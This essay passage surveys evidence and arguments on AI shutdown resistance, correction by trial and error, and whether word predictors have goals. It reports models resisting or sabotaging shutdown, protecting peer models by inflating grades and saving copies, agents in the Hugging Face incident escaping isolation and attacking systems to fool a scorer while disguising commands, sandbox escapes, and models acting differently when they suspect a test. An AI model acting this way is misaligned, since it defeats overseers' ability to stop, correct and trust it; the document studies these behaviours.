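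| o3 | Schlatter and colleagues | Allow it | 2% |
| GPT-5 | Schlatter and colleagues | Allow it | 0% |
| Grok 4 | Schlatter and colleagues | Allow it | 72% |
| Grok 4 | Schlatter and colleagues | Allow it before anything else | 2% |
| o4-mini | BlueDot | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | about 15% |
| o4-mini | BlueDot | Allow it before anything else (DeepMind style) | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Allow it before anything else, and how | 0% |

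The two sets of results hardly conflict. Palisade's clarified prompts also left some resistance when DeepMind's researchers ran them in their own environment, so the wording accounts for much of the difference. The researchers also didn't test Grok 4, which resisted shutdown most in Palisade's tests. Zero failures in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3 percent. Neither result would be a strong enough guarantee for a developer who interrupts a million agents a day.

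### What a better prompt proves

The main disagreement is over what the rewording shows. Google DeepMind concludes that the maths test points to accidents caused by unclear orders and gives little evidence that models pursue an agenda of their own. A commenter under the post objected that a model can work out that staying on would help it finish, and still give an explicit order more weight, in which case the reasoning is still there when the model obeys. Developers can add a sentence to the prompt for each bad idea they foresee, but the commenter doubted that they could foresee them all.

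One of the researchers replied that it matters a great deal where the goal comes from. If it comes from the prompt, the prompt can also overrule it, and the model is a powerful and dangerous tool. If a model kept the same goal from one conversation to the next whatever anyone told it, it would be a dangerous agent in its own right. The maths test gives no evidence of a goal that persists in this way. It does show that a harmless task can produce resistance when nobody has thought to rank shutdown above it. DeepMind's researchers found their successful wording only after studying the failures, and an operator with a misbehaving agent may not get the chance to do that.

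Another explanation is that the models might treat any task as a graded exercise and finish it at the expense of other orders. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, which could teach them to do this. One reader of Palisade's early results tested the idea by telling the models that they would earn points for the user's task unless a shutdown notice arrived, in which case they would earn points only for allowing the shutdown.

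With the best version of this prompt, adding that the model would never run again made no appreciable difference, although a similar line had increased resistance under Palisade's prompts. Resistance that disappears when the points change is weak evidence of a survival instinct. The reader had tuned the wording on two of the models, so the result is suggestive at best. It is also only partly reassuring, because if training on graded tasks causes the resistance, more of that training could increase it unless developers also reward models for stopping.

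Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophe. The evidence comes from one harmless task in one study, and the resistance came mostly from one model out of thirteen, Grok 4. He is right that resisting shutdown during a maths quiz is far from ending civilization. His point about Grok 4 is weaker, because o3 and GPT-5 allowed shutdown only after someone had told them to. He also thinks a model would give weight to a person's urgent request to stop, as his dog does, but no experiment has tested this. Palisade's models got a notice about a machine, and DeepMind's were told at most that a newer model would replace them. Nobody told the models in either test that carrying on would hurt people.

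### Models that protect other models

Unfinished work doesn't explain an experiment from Berkeley and Santa Cruz as well. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown or deletion. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain, where it must grade another model's work or look after the server that holds that model's files. Documents tell it about its past dealings with the other model, which will be shut down if it does its job honestly. The prompt doesn't ask it to prevent the shutdown.

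All eight models in the published study protected their peers to some extent. They gave inflated marks, prevented shutdowns or saved copies of the other model, and some behaved better when they thought people were watching. The rates depended heavily on the model and the scenario:

- Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7 percent of trials.
- Gemini 3 Pro saved a copy of the peer in up to 97 percent.
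- Gemini 3 Pro also prevented its *own* shutdown in 31 percent of trials when a peer was present, and in 1 percent when there was none.

Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the job openly, calling it unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. This is a nuisance for an operator, but a much smaller problem than a supervisor that secretly changes the marks.

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. They might be playing a role, copying patterns from their training data, or extending what safety training taught them about harm to cover other AI systems. Role-play is the obvious worry because OpenBrain is also the name of the company in a much-read 2025 scenario about AI escaping human control. A model that recognised the name might have continued the story. Song's team also ran one of the scenarios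 in software that companies use to build agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently saved the other model there too, although this more realistic setting used the same plot.

Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (October 2026) reports a similar result from Hagendorff's team at Stuttgart, which found that shutdowns were sabotaged in 38 percent of cases. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) adds that sabotage was more common when more agents were involved and when the shutdown was more final, and that the researchers attributed it to patterns in the training data.

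Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, criticise both kinds of experiment. They think ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance in the maths test, and they class the peer study as a stress test that applies a specialised kind of pressure. Their own benchmark uses seven ordinary office-computing jobs, such as finishing an analysis before a machine goes out of service. Each job has an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules usually forbid.

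Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models account for about two thirds of those cases. They took the shortcut in roughly 17 percent of their runs, compared with roughly 2 percent for the other eight models. Telling models that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. This again looks like models putting the task above the rules. But some of the shortcuts, such as taking another team's computing budget, have nothing to do with shutdown, so 5.1 percent isn't a rate of shutdown resistance.

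### The models of late 2026

Newer models show the same sensitivity to wording. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model resisted in 39 percent of tests when it was only warned of shutdown, and in 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an audit that DeepSeek commissioned but could not change, found that the larger model resisted being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases, and in 12 percent with extra guardrails around it. The higher figure matters because anyone can download the model and run it without the guardrails.

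According to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026), the audit's shutdown was due once the model had finished its task. DeepMind's three models never resisted shutdown at that point. If this description is accurate, DeepMind's explanation of unfinished work can't fully explain why DeepSeek's model resisted.

Both groups warn that the model often seemed to know it was in a test, and Faisal puts the share at 80 percent of the unguarded runs. This could distort the results in either direction. A model may resist because it thinks the shutdown is a puzzle, or behave better than usual because it thinks it is being watched.

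Cases from real use avoid the problem, but they are rare. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) describes one that OpenAI disclosed in October. A model working as a researcher's assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, but instead wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. After a person gave it the key, it moved itself to the new set-up and kept running. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this was not misalignment, but that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

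### Whether a model could succeed

In all of these shutdown tests, the switch was software within the model's reach. A model succeeded if it got past that software, but the researchers could still end the experiment at any time. To stop a determined operator from shutting it down, a model would also have to keep control of its hardware, or get itself running somewhere else and stay there.

In July 2025 Palisade judged that current models posed no significant threat to human control, because they couldn't make and carry out long plans. In November 2026 Concordia AI still found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had only limited ability to copy itself or to act covertly over long periods. But in the same audit it rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best available models, so the finding is weak evidence about the strongest systems. Two other incidents in OpenAI's October disclosure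 are more worrying. One internal model exploited a security flaw to get into chip-design servers during an evaluation, and another copied source code out of a protected environment during training. Neither model was escaping a shutdown, but both got past barriers meant to stop them.

Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects a working kill switch to become harder to find and use as AI improves. For now, the lay answer "unplug it" would probably work for any model that runs only in its developer's data center, if somebody notices the trouble and acts.

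### Whether people would press the switch

Companies already rely partly on models to notice problems in other models. If a supervising model protects its peers, as Gemini did in the Berkeley study, the warning may never reach a person. Even if it does, the evidence may be unclear, and shutting down a system that many businesses rely on is expensive.

Two members of the US Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, want to settle in advance who can give the order. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) gives its two main terms:

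- Developers of the most powerful AI systems must maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.
- The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the shutdown power as meant for certain emergencies. Critics think it could too easily be abused, and Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". The requirement of catastrophic harm makes that an exaggeration, but the worry has some basis, because the test in the sponsors' summary is what a system *can* do. A very capable system might meet it without having done anything wrong.

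A government could also wait too long to act. The bill would let officials act, but it wouldn't ensure that they recognise a danger, especially one that a model is hiding. It had not passed as of late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took their seats.

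Neither of the bill's main terms requires a model to accept shutdown. A written rule requiring this wouldn't be enough by itself, because OpenAI had already written about the importance of being able to turn an agent off before o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 trials.

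## "We will fix problems as they appear": correction by trial and error

OpenAI's o3 mostly stopped resisting shutdown once researchers told it to allow itself to be shut down. To a lay listener, that is how things ought to go. A test revealed a fault, someone worked out a likely cause, and a change of wording mostly fixed it. People made lifts, cars and medicines safe in roughly this way, so the lay listener expects that we will fix AI's misbehaviour too.

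Like "we can turn it off", this objection rejects the premise that correction fails, but it relies on a weaker assumption. People don't have to overpower a hostile machine if they keep finding faults while the faults are small. The usual reply is that there are no second tries with superintelligence. Some specialists know that reply well and still expect AI to become safe through iterative correction, which means finding each system's faults and fixing them before or while building the next.

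### Jet engines and flying saucers

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made the best-known comparison. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he likened Yudkowsky's warnings to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people on board and hope it worked. Nobody would do that, and airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, most of it too technical to explain to the public. In a version that TechSpot reports, he asked how anyone in 1930, before the first turbojet was built, could have explained how to make one safe.

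LeCun draws two conclusions from this. The first is that nobody can make a machine safe before there is a design for it. Until then, he says in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, "we are discussing the sex of angels". The second is that mistakes along the way "may hurt some people", as cars and airplanes have, but won't wipe out humanity. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. LeCun's second conclusion already allows for deaths, but the jet comparison doesn't establish an upper limit on them. A failed engine rarely kills many more people than the plane was carrying, and nobody has shown that AI failures have a similar limit.

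His view has not softened since he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, he answered disaster scenarios by saying that email brought spam and scams, and people fixed those too. Some spam remains, but his argument only requires that people can live with it, as they do.

In *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), the economist Nicholas Decker uses the aviation industry as his example. He is arguing against AI 2040, a plan to pause AI at a high level of capability and use it to research alignment before going further. He writes that there is no grand theory of why planes crash, apart from gravity. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections. Engineers don't have to wait for a crash, because they can test ahead of time, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs. Nobody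 is working out how to stop flying saucers from crashing, he argues, and if someone invents them, engineers will test and patch them like anything else.

Decker adds two claims that LeCun's comparison doesn't depend on. He thinks training a model to write code and training it not to kill everyone are the same sort of job, so "An aligned AI is simply a capable one." This comes close to saying that alignment happens by default, which is a separate objection with its own evidence. He also expects AIs to monitor other AIs, and doesn't see why people think this will fail. One reason to think so is that, in the Berkeley experiments, models inflated other models' marks to save them from shutdown.

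### Small jobs first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more detailed version in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They first argue that organisations require a system to prove reliable in less important decisions long before they let it make important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A machine that takes orders that literally would therefore never be given control of a power grid.

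They think the market often enforces this. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its license after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit there are exceptions, such as social media companies, which had weaker incentives because social harms are much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than collisions are to a car.

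The paperclip robot fails visibly, but a system that behaved well in every small job until it had enough power to misbehave would pass all the same tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that better AI also makes deception easier to detect, and that developers have an advantage over the system they are checking because they can examine its internals.

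They also don't rely on catching every bad system. They favor resilience, which they define, following earlier writers, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. This means taking steps in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, such as hardening infrastructure, setting up early warning systems, requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like, though they acknowledge that some would not. Releasing powerful models openly, for example, would spread defensive tools widely but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

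*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) cites computer security as a precedent. The internet brought self-spreading malware, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at patching it. Programs that find flaws at a scale no human could match have been free for years, and defenders came to rely on them. The essay is mostly about people misusing AI, and an outside attacker is easier to plan for than a misaligned model that also runs some of the systems meant to stop it. Still, security measures that are good enough can stop a misaligned model as well as a human attacker.

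Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, takes the risk of AI takeover much more seriously than LeCun does, but he too expects to learn from systems that are too weak to be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists what could make him more or less optimistic, including whether AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. If a weak model lies to its overseers, for example, researchers can study the lie and test remedies.

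### What trial and error requires

In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal split. The cause was fatigue, the same kind of fault as in Decker's example, and later airliners had stronger fuselages as a result. For AI to become safe in this way, three things have to be true of it that were true of the Comet:

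1. Failures are visible. Somebody notices that something went wrong and can find out why.
2. Failures are survivable. Enough people and institutions are left to make the repair.
3. Fixes carry over. What engineers learn from one system still works on the stronger system that replaces it.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the first condition. Suppose a system has 100 faults, and each round of testing finds and fixes half of those that remain. After five rounds, about 3 are left. If 10 of the 100 never show in testing, perhaps because the system behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, about 13 are left after five rounds, and further rounds won't remove those 10.

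| Rounds of testing | Faults left if all can show | Faults left if 10 never show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 55 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

The testers can't tell which column they are in, because their progress looks excellent in both. They find half as many faults in each round as in the one before, and almost none by the tenth.

New models also add faults. If each one adds 10 that testing can reveal, and there is time for only one round of fixing before the next model, the number of these faults levels off at 10. With two rounds per model, it levels off at about 3. Allowing more time between models therefore greatly reduces the number of faults that testing can reveal, but it doesn't reduce the number of hidden ones.

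The second condition can fail even when the other two hold. If each round carried a 1 percent chance of a disaster that nobody recovers from, the total risk would be about 5 percent over five rounds and about 40 percent over fifty. Aviation could continue despite thousands of deaths because no single crash could end it.

### The first attempt that has to work

Yudkowsky and Soares think the second condition fails the first time an AI system is strong enough to defeat humanity. People can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but the methods for controlling this one have to work, because if they don't, nobody will be around to improve them. Their book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that AIs already do things nobody asked for, and that for now this "can be kind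 of cute", since the AIs don't succeed.

Yudkowsky's argument applies even to engineers who test carefully, so LeCun's jet analogy doesn't answer it. LeCun took him to be imagining engineers who switch on a superintelligence without testing it. Engineers can fly a new airliner over the Atlantic with only a test crew aboard, in the same air it will meet with passengers. But no safe test of an AI can include a real chance to take over the world, and a system that can tell a real chance from a fake one may act differently when the chance is real.

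Christiano's position is stronger because he already agrees that the first critical attempt has to work. Many first attempts do work. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed nearly everything except the landing, flying a lunar lander to within about fifteen kilometres of the Moon's surface. Apollo 11 landed two months later, on the first try. The Moon's gravity was the same for the rehearsal and the landing. It is less clear that a rehearsal with AI would be as faithful, because a system might behave differently when it is being tested.

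The number of chances to learn from weaker systems depends on how fast AI progresses. *The Problem*, which argues that the danger is extreme, predicts that AI with human-level generality will quickly lead to superintelligence. It notes that in board games and protein structure prediction, AI spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals before far surpassing them. If that happened in every domain, the last system too weak to defeat humanity might be very different from the first one strong enough, and lessons from earlier systems would be less likely to carry over. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) takes a middle view. It estimates that AI safety requires more person-years of work than steam engines did and probably fewer than the Apollo program, and guesses that 10 to 20 percent of the work is done. It forecasts that the field won't finish in time at its present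 rate.

Another answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is resilience, which means stopping any system from being able to win. If banks, laboratories and power stations are hard to break into, and their defenders have AI nearly as good as the attacker's, a system must be far more capable before it threatens everyone. This is a good answer if the defences exist, but Kapoor and Narayanan describe governments' record on resilience as underwhelming, and blame much of that on the slowness of the US federal government. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that even if AI's effects have been gradual so far, as those of past technologies were, it doesn't follow that its later effects will be.

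Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with aviation. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, a page of their book's online supplement, they praise American air traffic control, which has had about one fatal accident per twenty million flight hours, and note that investigators write nearly two hundred pages about a single crash. They doubt that AI companies take their own problem as seriously. This complaint is separate from the one about first attempts, and a company could act on it immediately.

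### Would it work on you?

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Decker in 2026 with a story in which Decker falls into a chasm and lands in Hell, where demons enslave him and make him do clerical work. The demons aren't much cleverer than he is, and they are very slow, but they are nine feet tall and he can't fight them. They beat him when he makes a mistake and harder when he tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. Then he finds out that they plan to make millions of super-strong copies of him and his friends, who will outnumber the demons a thousand to one.

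Decker asks several demons how they will keep control of their slaves. One says that beating has solved every problem so far and will solve the next ones. A duke says there is no point in theorising about super-strong slaves before they have some, and suggests appointing a few of the slaves to report on the rest. A scholar relies on insurance, since slave traders with badly trained slaves would pay higher premiums. When Decker asks whether the slaves might obey only until they are strong enough to rebel, the scholar hits him for thinking it and considers the matter closed.

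The story is a good reply to the flying saucer argument. Decker wrongly assumes that testing and patching work the same way for every machine. An airplane has no stake in the result of its test, but the slave has every reason to pass his and then revolt. The beatings change the behavior the demons see, and the demons mistake this for a change in what he wants.

The analogy works less well against Christiano, or against Narayanan and Kapoor. The demons have only a club, while a developer can run the same model ten thousand times from the same starting point, stage a fake opportunity to escape, look inside the model for signs of deception, and alter it directly. Decker's character also wanted his freedom before he met a demon, whereas whatever goals a language model has come from training, which the developer runs.

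Alexander anticipates some of this. He says nobody knows in detail what such training changes. A child whose parents punish him for stealing cookies may come to see that stealing is wrong, or may learn not to get caught. If developers reward a model for solving tasks that have no honest solution, and penalise it whenever they catch it cheating, they could easily teach it not to get caught. He places AI somewhere between airplanes and people, and allows in a footnote that bad habits learned on such tasks don't seem to spread immediately to very different settings. So the story shows that correction can fail while appearing to succeed. It doesn't show whether current models are like the slave, but some evidence on that came from models in the summer of 2026.

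### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were supposed to work alone got onto the internet, exchanged messages, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible.

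METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, investigated the agents' motives. Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had assumed that a few agents were looking for an answer key, but 1,200 had found each other and about 700 had joined the attack. They already knew how to produce the answers. Most wanted to learn enough about the automated scorer to fool it, because they thought it would detect their cheating. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to help the group. The effort was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about.

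It ended on July 19, when a security alert led OpenAI staff to the activity and they began stopping the tests. The next day they connected the activity to an attack that Hugging Face had disclosed without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

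People who trust in correction can compare this incident to an aviation accident, because the damage was limited, investigators found causes, and engineers are fixing them. For instance, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI now trains models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Hugging Face credited its own AI with an integral part in detecting and investigating the attack, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

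Several commentators think even "rogue" is too strong. One expert told Scientific American that the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, worries that self-serving hype will steer regulators toward the wrong fixes. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames inadequate restrictions and points out that METR's inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. He is right about the restrictions, but he also writes that the agents were coordinating as instructed, whereas OpenAI and Cotra both say the agents were meant to be isolated from one another.

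Others read the incident as evidence that patching isn't enough. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an open secret among developers that they had long expected something like this and still don't know how to prevent it. Alexander contrasts this with wind-tunnel testing, where airplanes don't conspire to subvert the test. Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that would begin with the AI company itself, though this judgement of severity is hard to check. Her worry that this could be the last clear warning is easier to assess. These agents were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people, but in about 7 percent of the transcripts she studied, an agent had disguised which command it was running. A later group that tried to hide from human investigators might leave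 much less to find.

The weeks before the attack count most against Decker's method. An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't grasp what it meant. Security staff closed the gap they knew about, and testing resumed. Within days the agents had found another way to talk to each other. Staff had fixed a small problem, as Decker recommends, but the agents still had the same reason to look for another gap.

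By the three conditions, the failure was plainly survivable. It was also visible, though nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert that ended it. The incident also exposes a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which a system has to succeed at small jobs before anyone trusts it with big ones. These agents did their damage during the test, before anyone had trusted them with any job.

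### Whether the fixes are working

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Anthropic found that a later version, Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less likely to escape from its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

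The improvement came while the models were getting better at finding security flaws, which counts against the idea that every gain in capability makes a model harder to correct. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, a reduction equivalent to more than six of the halving rounds in the table. But this remedy doesn't change the model itself, so it works only where someone applies it, which no one had done in July.

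Much of the repair work targets faults that have already appeared. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, because agents in the July attack had followed orders from other agents. It also used hindsight to improve its monitors at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so their success in flagging that behaviour afterwards may be little evidence of how well they would catch a new kind. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. In the table, going from five rounds to ten removes nearly all the faults that can show but none of the ten hidden ones.

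Some faults stay hidden only because nobody looks in the right place. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems during tests. It found three. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in light of such disclosures. An airline regulator would recognise all of this as good practice, including the admission that the first search missed a case.

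A wider search can't find faults that a model shows only when it thinks nobody is testing it. Suppose that in 96 percent of test runs a model wonders whether it is being tested. A thousand runs would then include only about forty in which it didn't wonder. If it broke the rules in 3 percent of those forty, testers would expect to see about one violation.

Anthropic's own audits suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes changes what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model rated how far Mythos 5.2's internal sense of being tested had shaped its behavior, and found a link to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how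 much. It could find out by comparing how the same model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of Mythos 5.2's improvement would hold outside the test.

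## "It only predicts the next word": prediction, simulation and goals

People who hear that hundreds of AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face sometimes answer that these were only language models, which just predict the next word, as phone keyboards have done harmlessly for years. People who make this objection reject the short argument's premise about agency, and they combine two claims. The first is that a system built on word prediction can't be very capable, and the second is that such a system has no goals of its own, however capable it gets.

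Results from 2026 have refuted the first claim. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, and a computer checked the proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Models like these go through extensive post-training, so the results can't be credited to prediction alone. But the lay objection is about the systems that companies build from word predictors, and those can evidently do original mathematics. The claim about goals is harder to settle, and specialists defend several versions of it.

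### How prediction works

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

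A base model learns these probabilities from text that people have already written. At each position, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss for a whole text is the sum:

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

If a text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90 percent, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At 1 percent, it would add 4.6. Training adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to reduce the total loss.

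The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. Suppose people finish some sentence with "yes" 70 percent of the time and with "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 99 percent has an average loss of 1.39. Overstating how often either ending occurs raises the loss. The model can't influence the ending, because the text was finished before training began. A chess program learns to make moves that lead to a win, but a base model's prediction during training affects only its score on that token.

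The same base model can therefore continue as a kind speaker or a cruel one. Imagine that it gets one of two openings, with these invented probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | "The nurse took the old man's hand and said, 'You are …" | "The guard kicked the old man's chair and said, 'You are …" |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 12% | 0.5% |
| worthless | 0.1% | 9% |

The network is identical in both cases. Only the opening differs, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model itself is kind.

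The opening of a text often leaves the speaker's character uncertain, so a good predictor has to assign some probability to each possible character. Suppose the text so far suggests a kind speaker with 90 percent probability and a cruel one with 10 percent. The kind speaker would say "idiot" next one time in a hundred, and the cruel one would say it one time in five. If "idiot" comes up, the probability of the cruel speaker rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009), or 69 percent, and the predictor will usually continue in the cruel speaker's voice. Something like this may explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them in February 2023.

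### What the stock reply leaves out

The usual answer to "it's only autocomplete" is that predicting text well requires a model of the world and the people in it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. Continuing it correctly takes some grasp of long multiplication. They also gave a Claude base model the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model had David write a lukewarm reference, which required keeping track of what each character wanted and what Linda didn't know.

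This is a good reply to someone who thinks a word predictor can't be capable. But a network can model David's ambition without having any ambition itself, just as a novelist can write a convincing poisoner without wanting to poison anyone. The network that continued David's side of the story could have continued Linda's equally well, though the two want opposite things. An advocate who stops here has defended the capability premise but not the agency premise.

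### Simulators and role play

The most influential expert version of the objection is *Simulators*, an essay posted on the LessWrong forum in 2022 by a pseudonymous writer, janus. In janus's terms, a base model is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. The laws of physics govern everything a person does during an exam, but if the person fails, that isn't a failure of the laws. Similarly, a character in the text may want something badly, while the network that generates him is no more directed at his goal than at his enemy's.

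Some people reply that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict text. An agent with that goal might try to make the world more predictable, or resist being switched off. The essay answers that a base model learns from finished text and never from the effects of its own output, so training gives it no reason to make future text easier to predict. The essay also argues, as a counterpart to the orthogonality thesis, that a good predictor can simulate agents with any goals, so the characters it simulates may still be harmful.

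Shanahan and colleagues describe the same thing as role play, and they illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can give consistent answers without picking one, then name an object that fits them all when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They think the model likewise keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation, rather than starting with just one, and that each new line narrows the range.

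Shanahan and colleagues also use regeneration to distinguish between kinds of false statement. A model that is making things up will give very different answers on different runs. If its information is out of date, it will give the same wrong answer each time, like a model from before the 2022 World Cup that names France as champions. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent with one listener, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. They imagine a chatbot selling overpriced cars, where one buyer knows only a car's mileage and another only its age. The chatbot must tell them different lies, so a tester who plays both buyers in turn can catch it.

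On this account there is no hidden self under the characters, and it is "role-play all the way down". But the account describes base models. The paper says it is unclear how far the account still applies after reinforcement learning, and that the line between simulator and character may start to break down. It also cites an experiment in which certain kinds of training on human feedback made models more inclined to express a desire for self-preservation.

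### The assistant as a character

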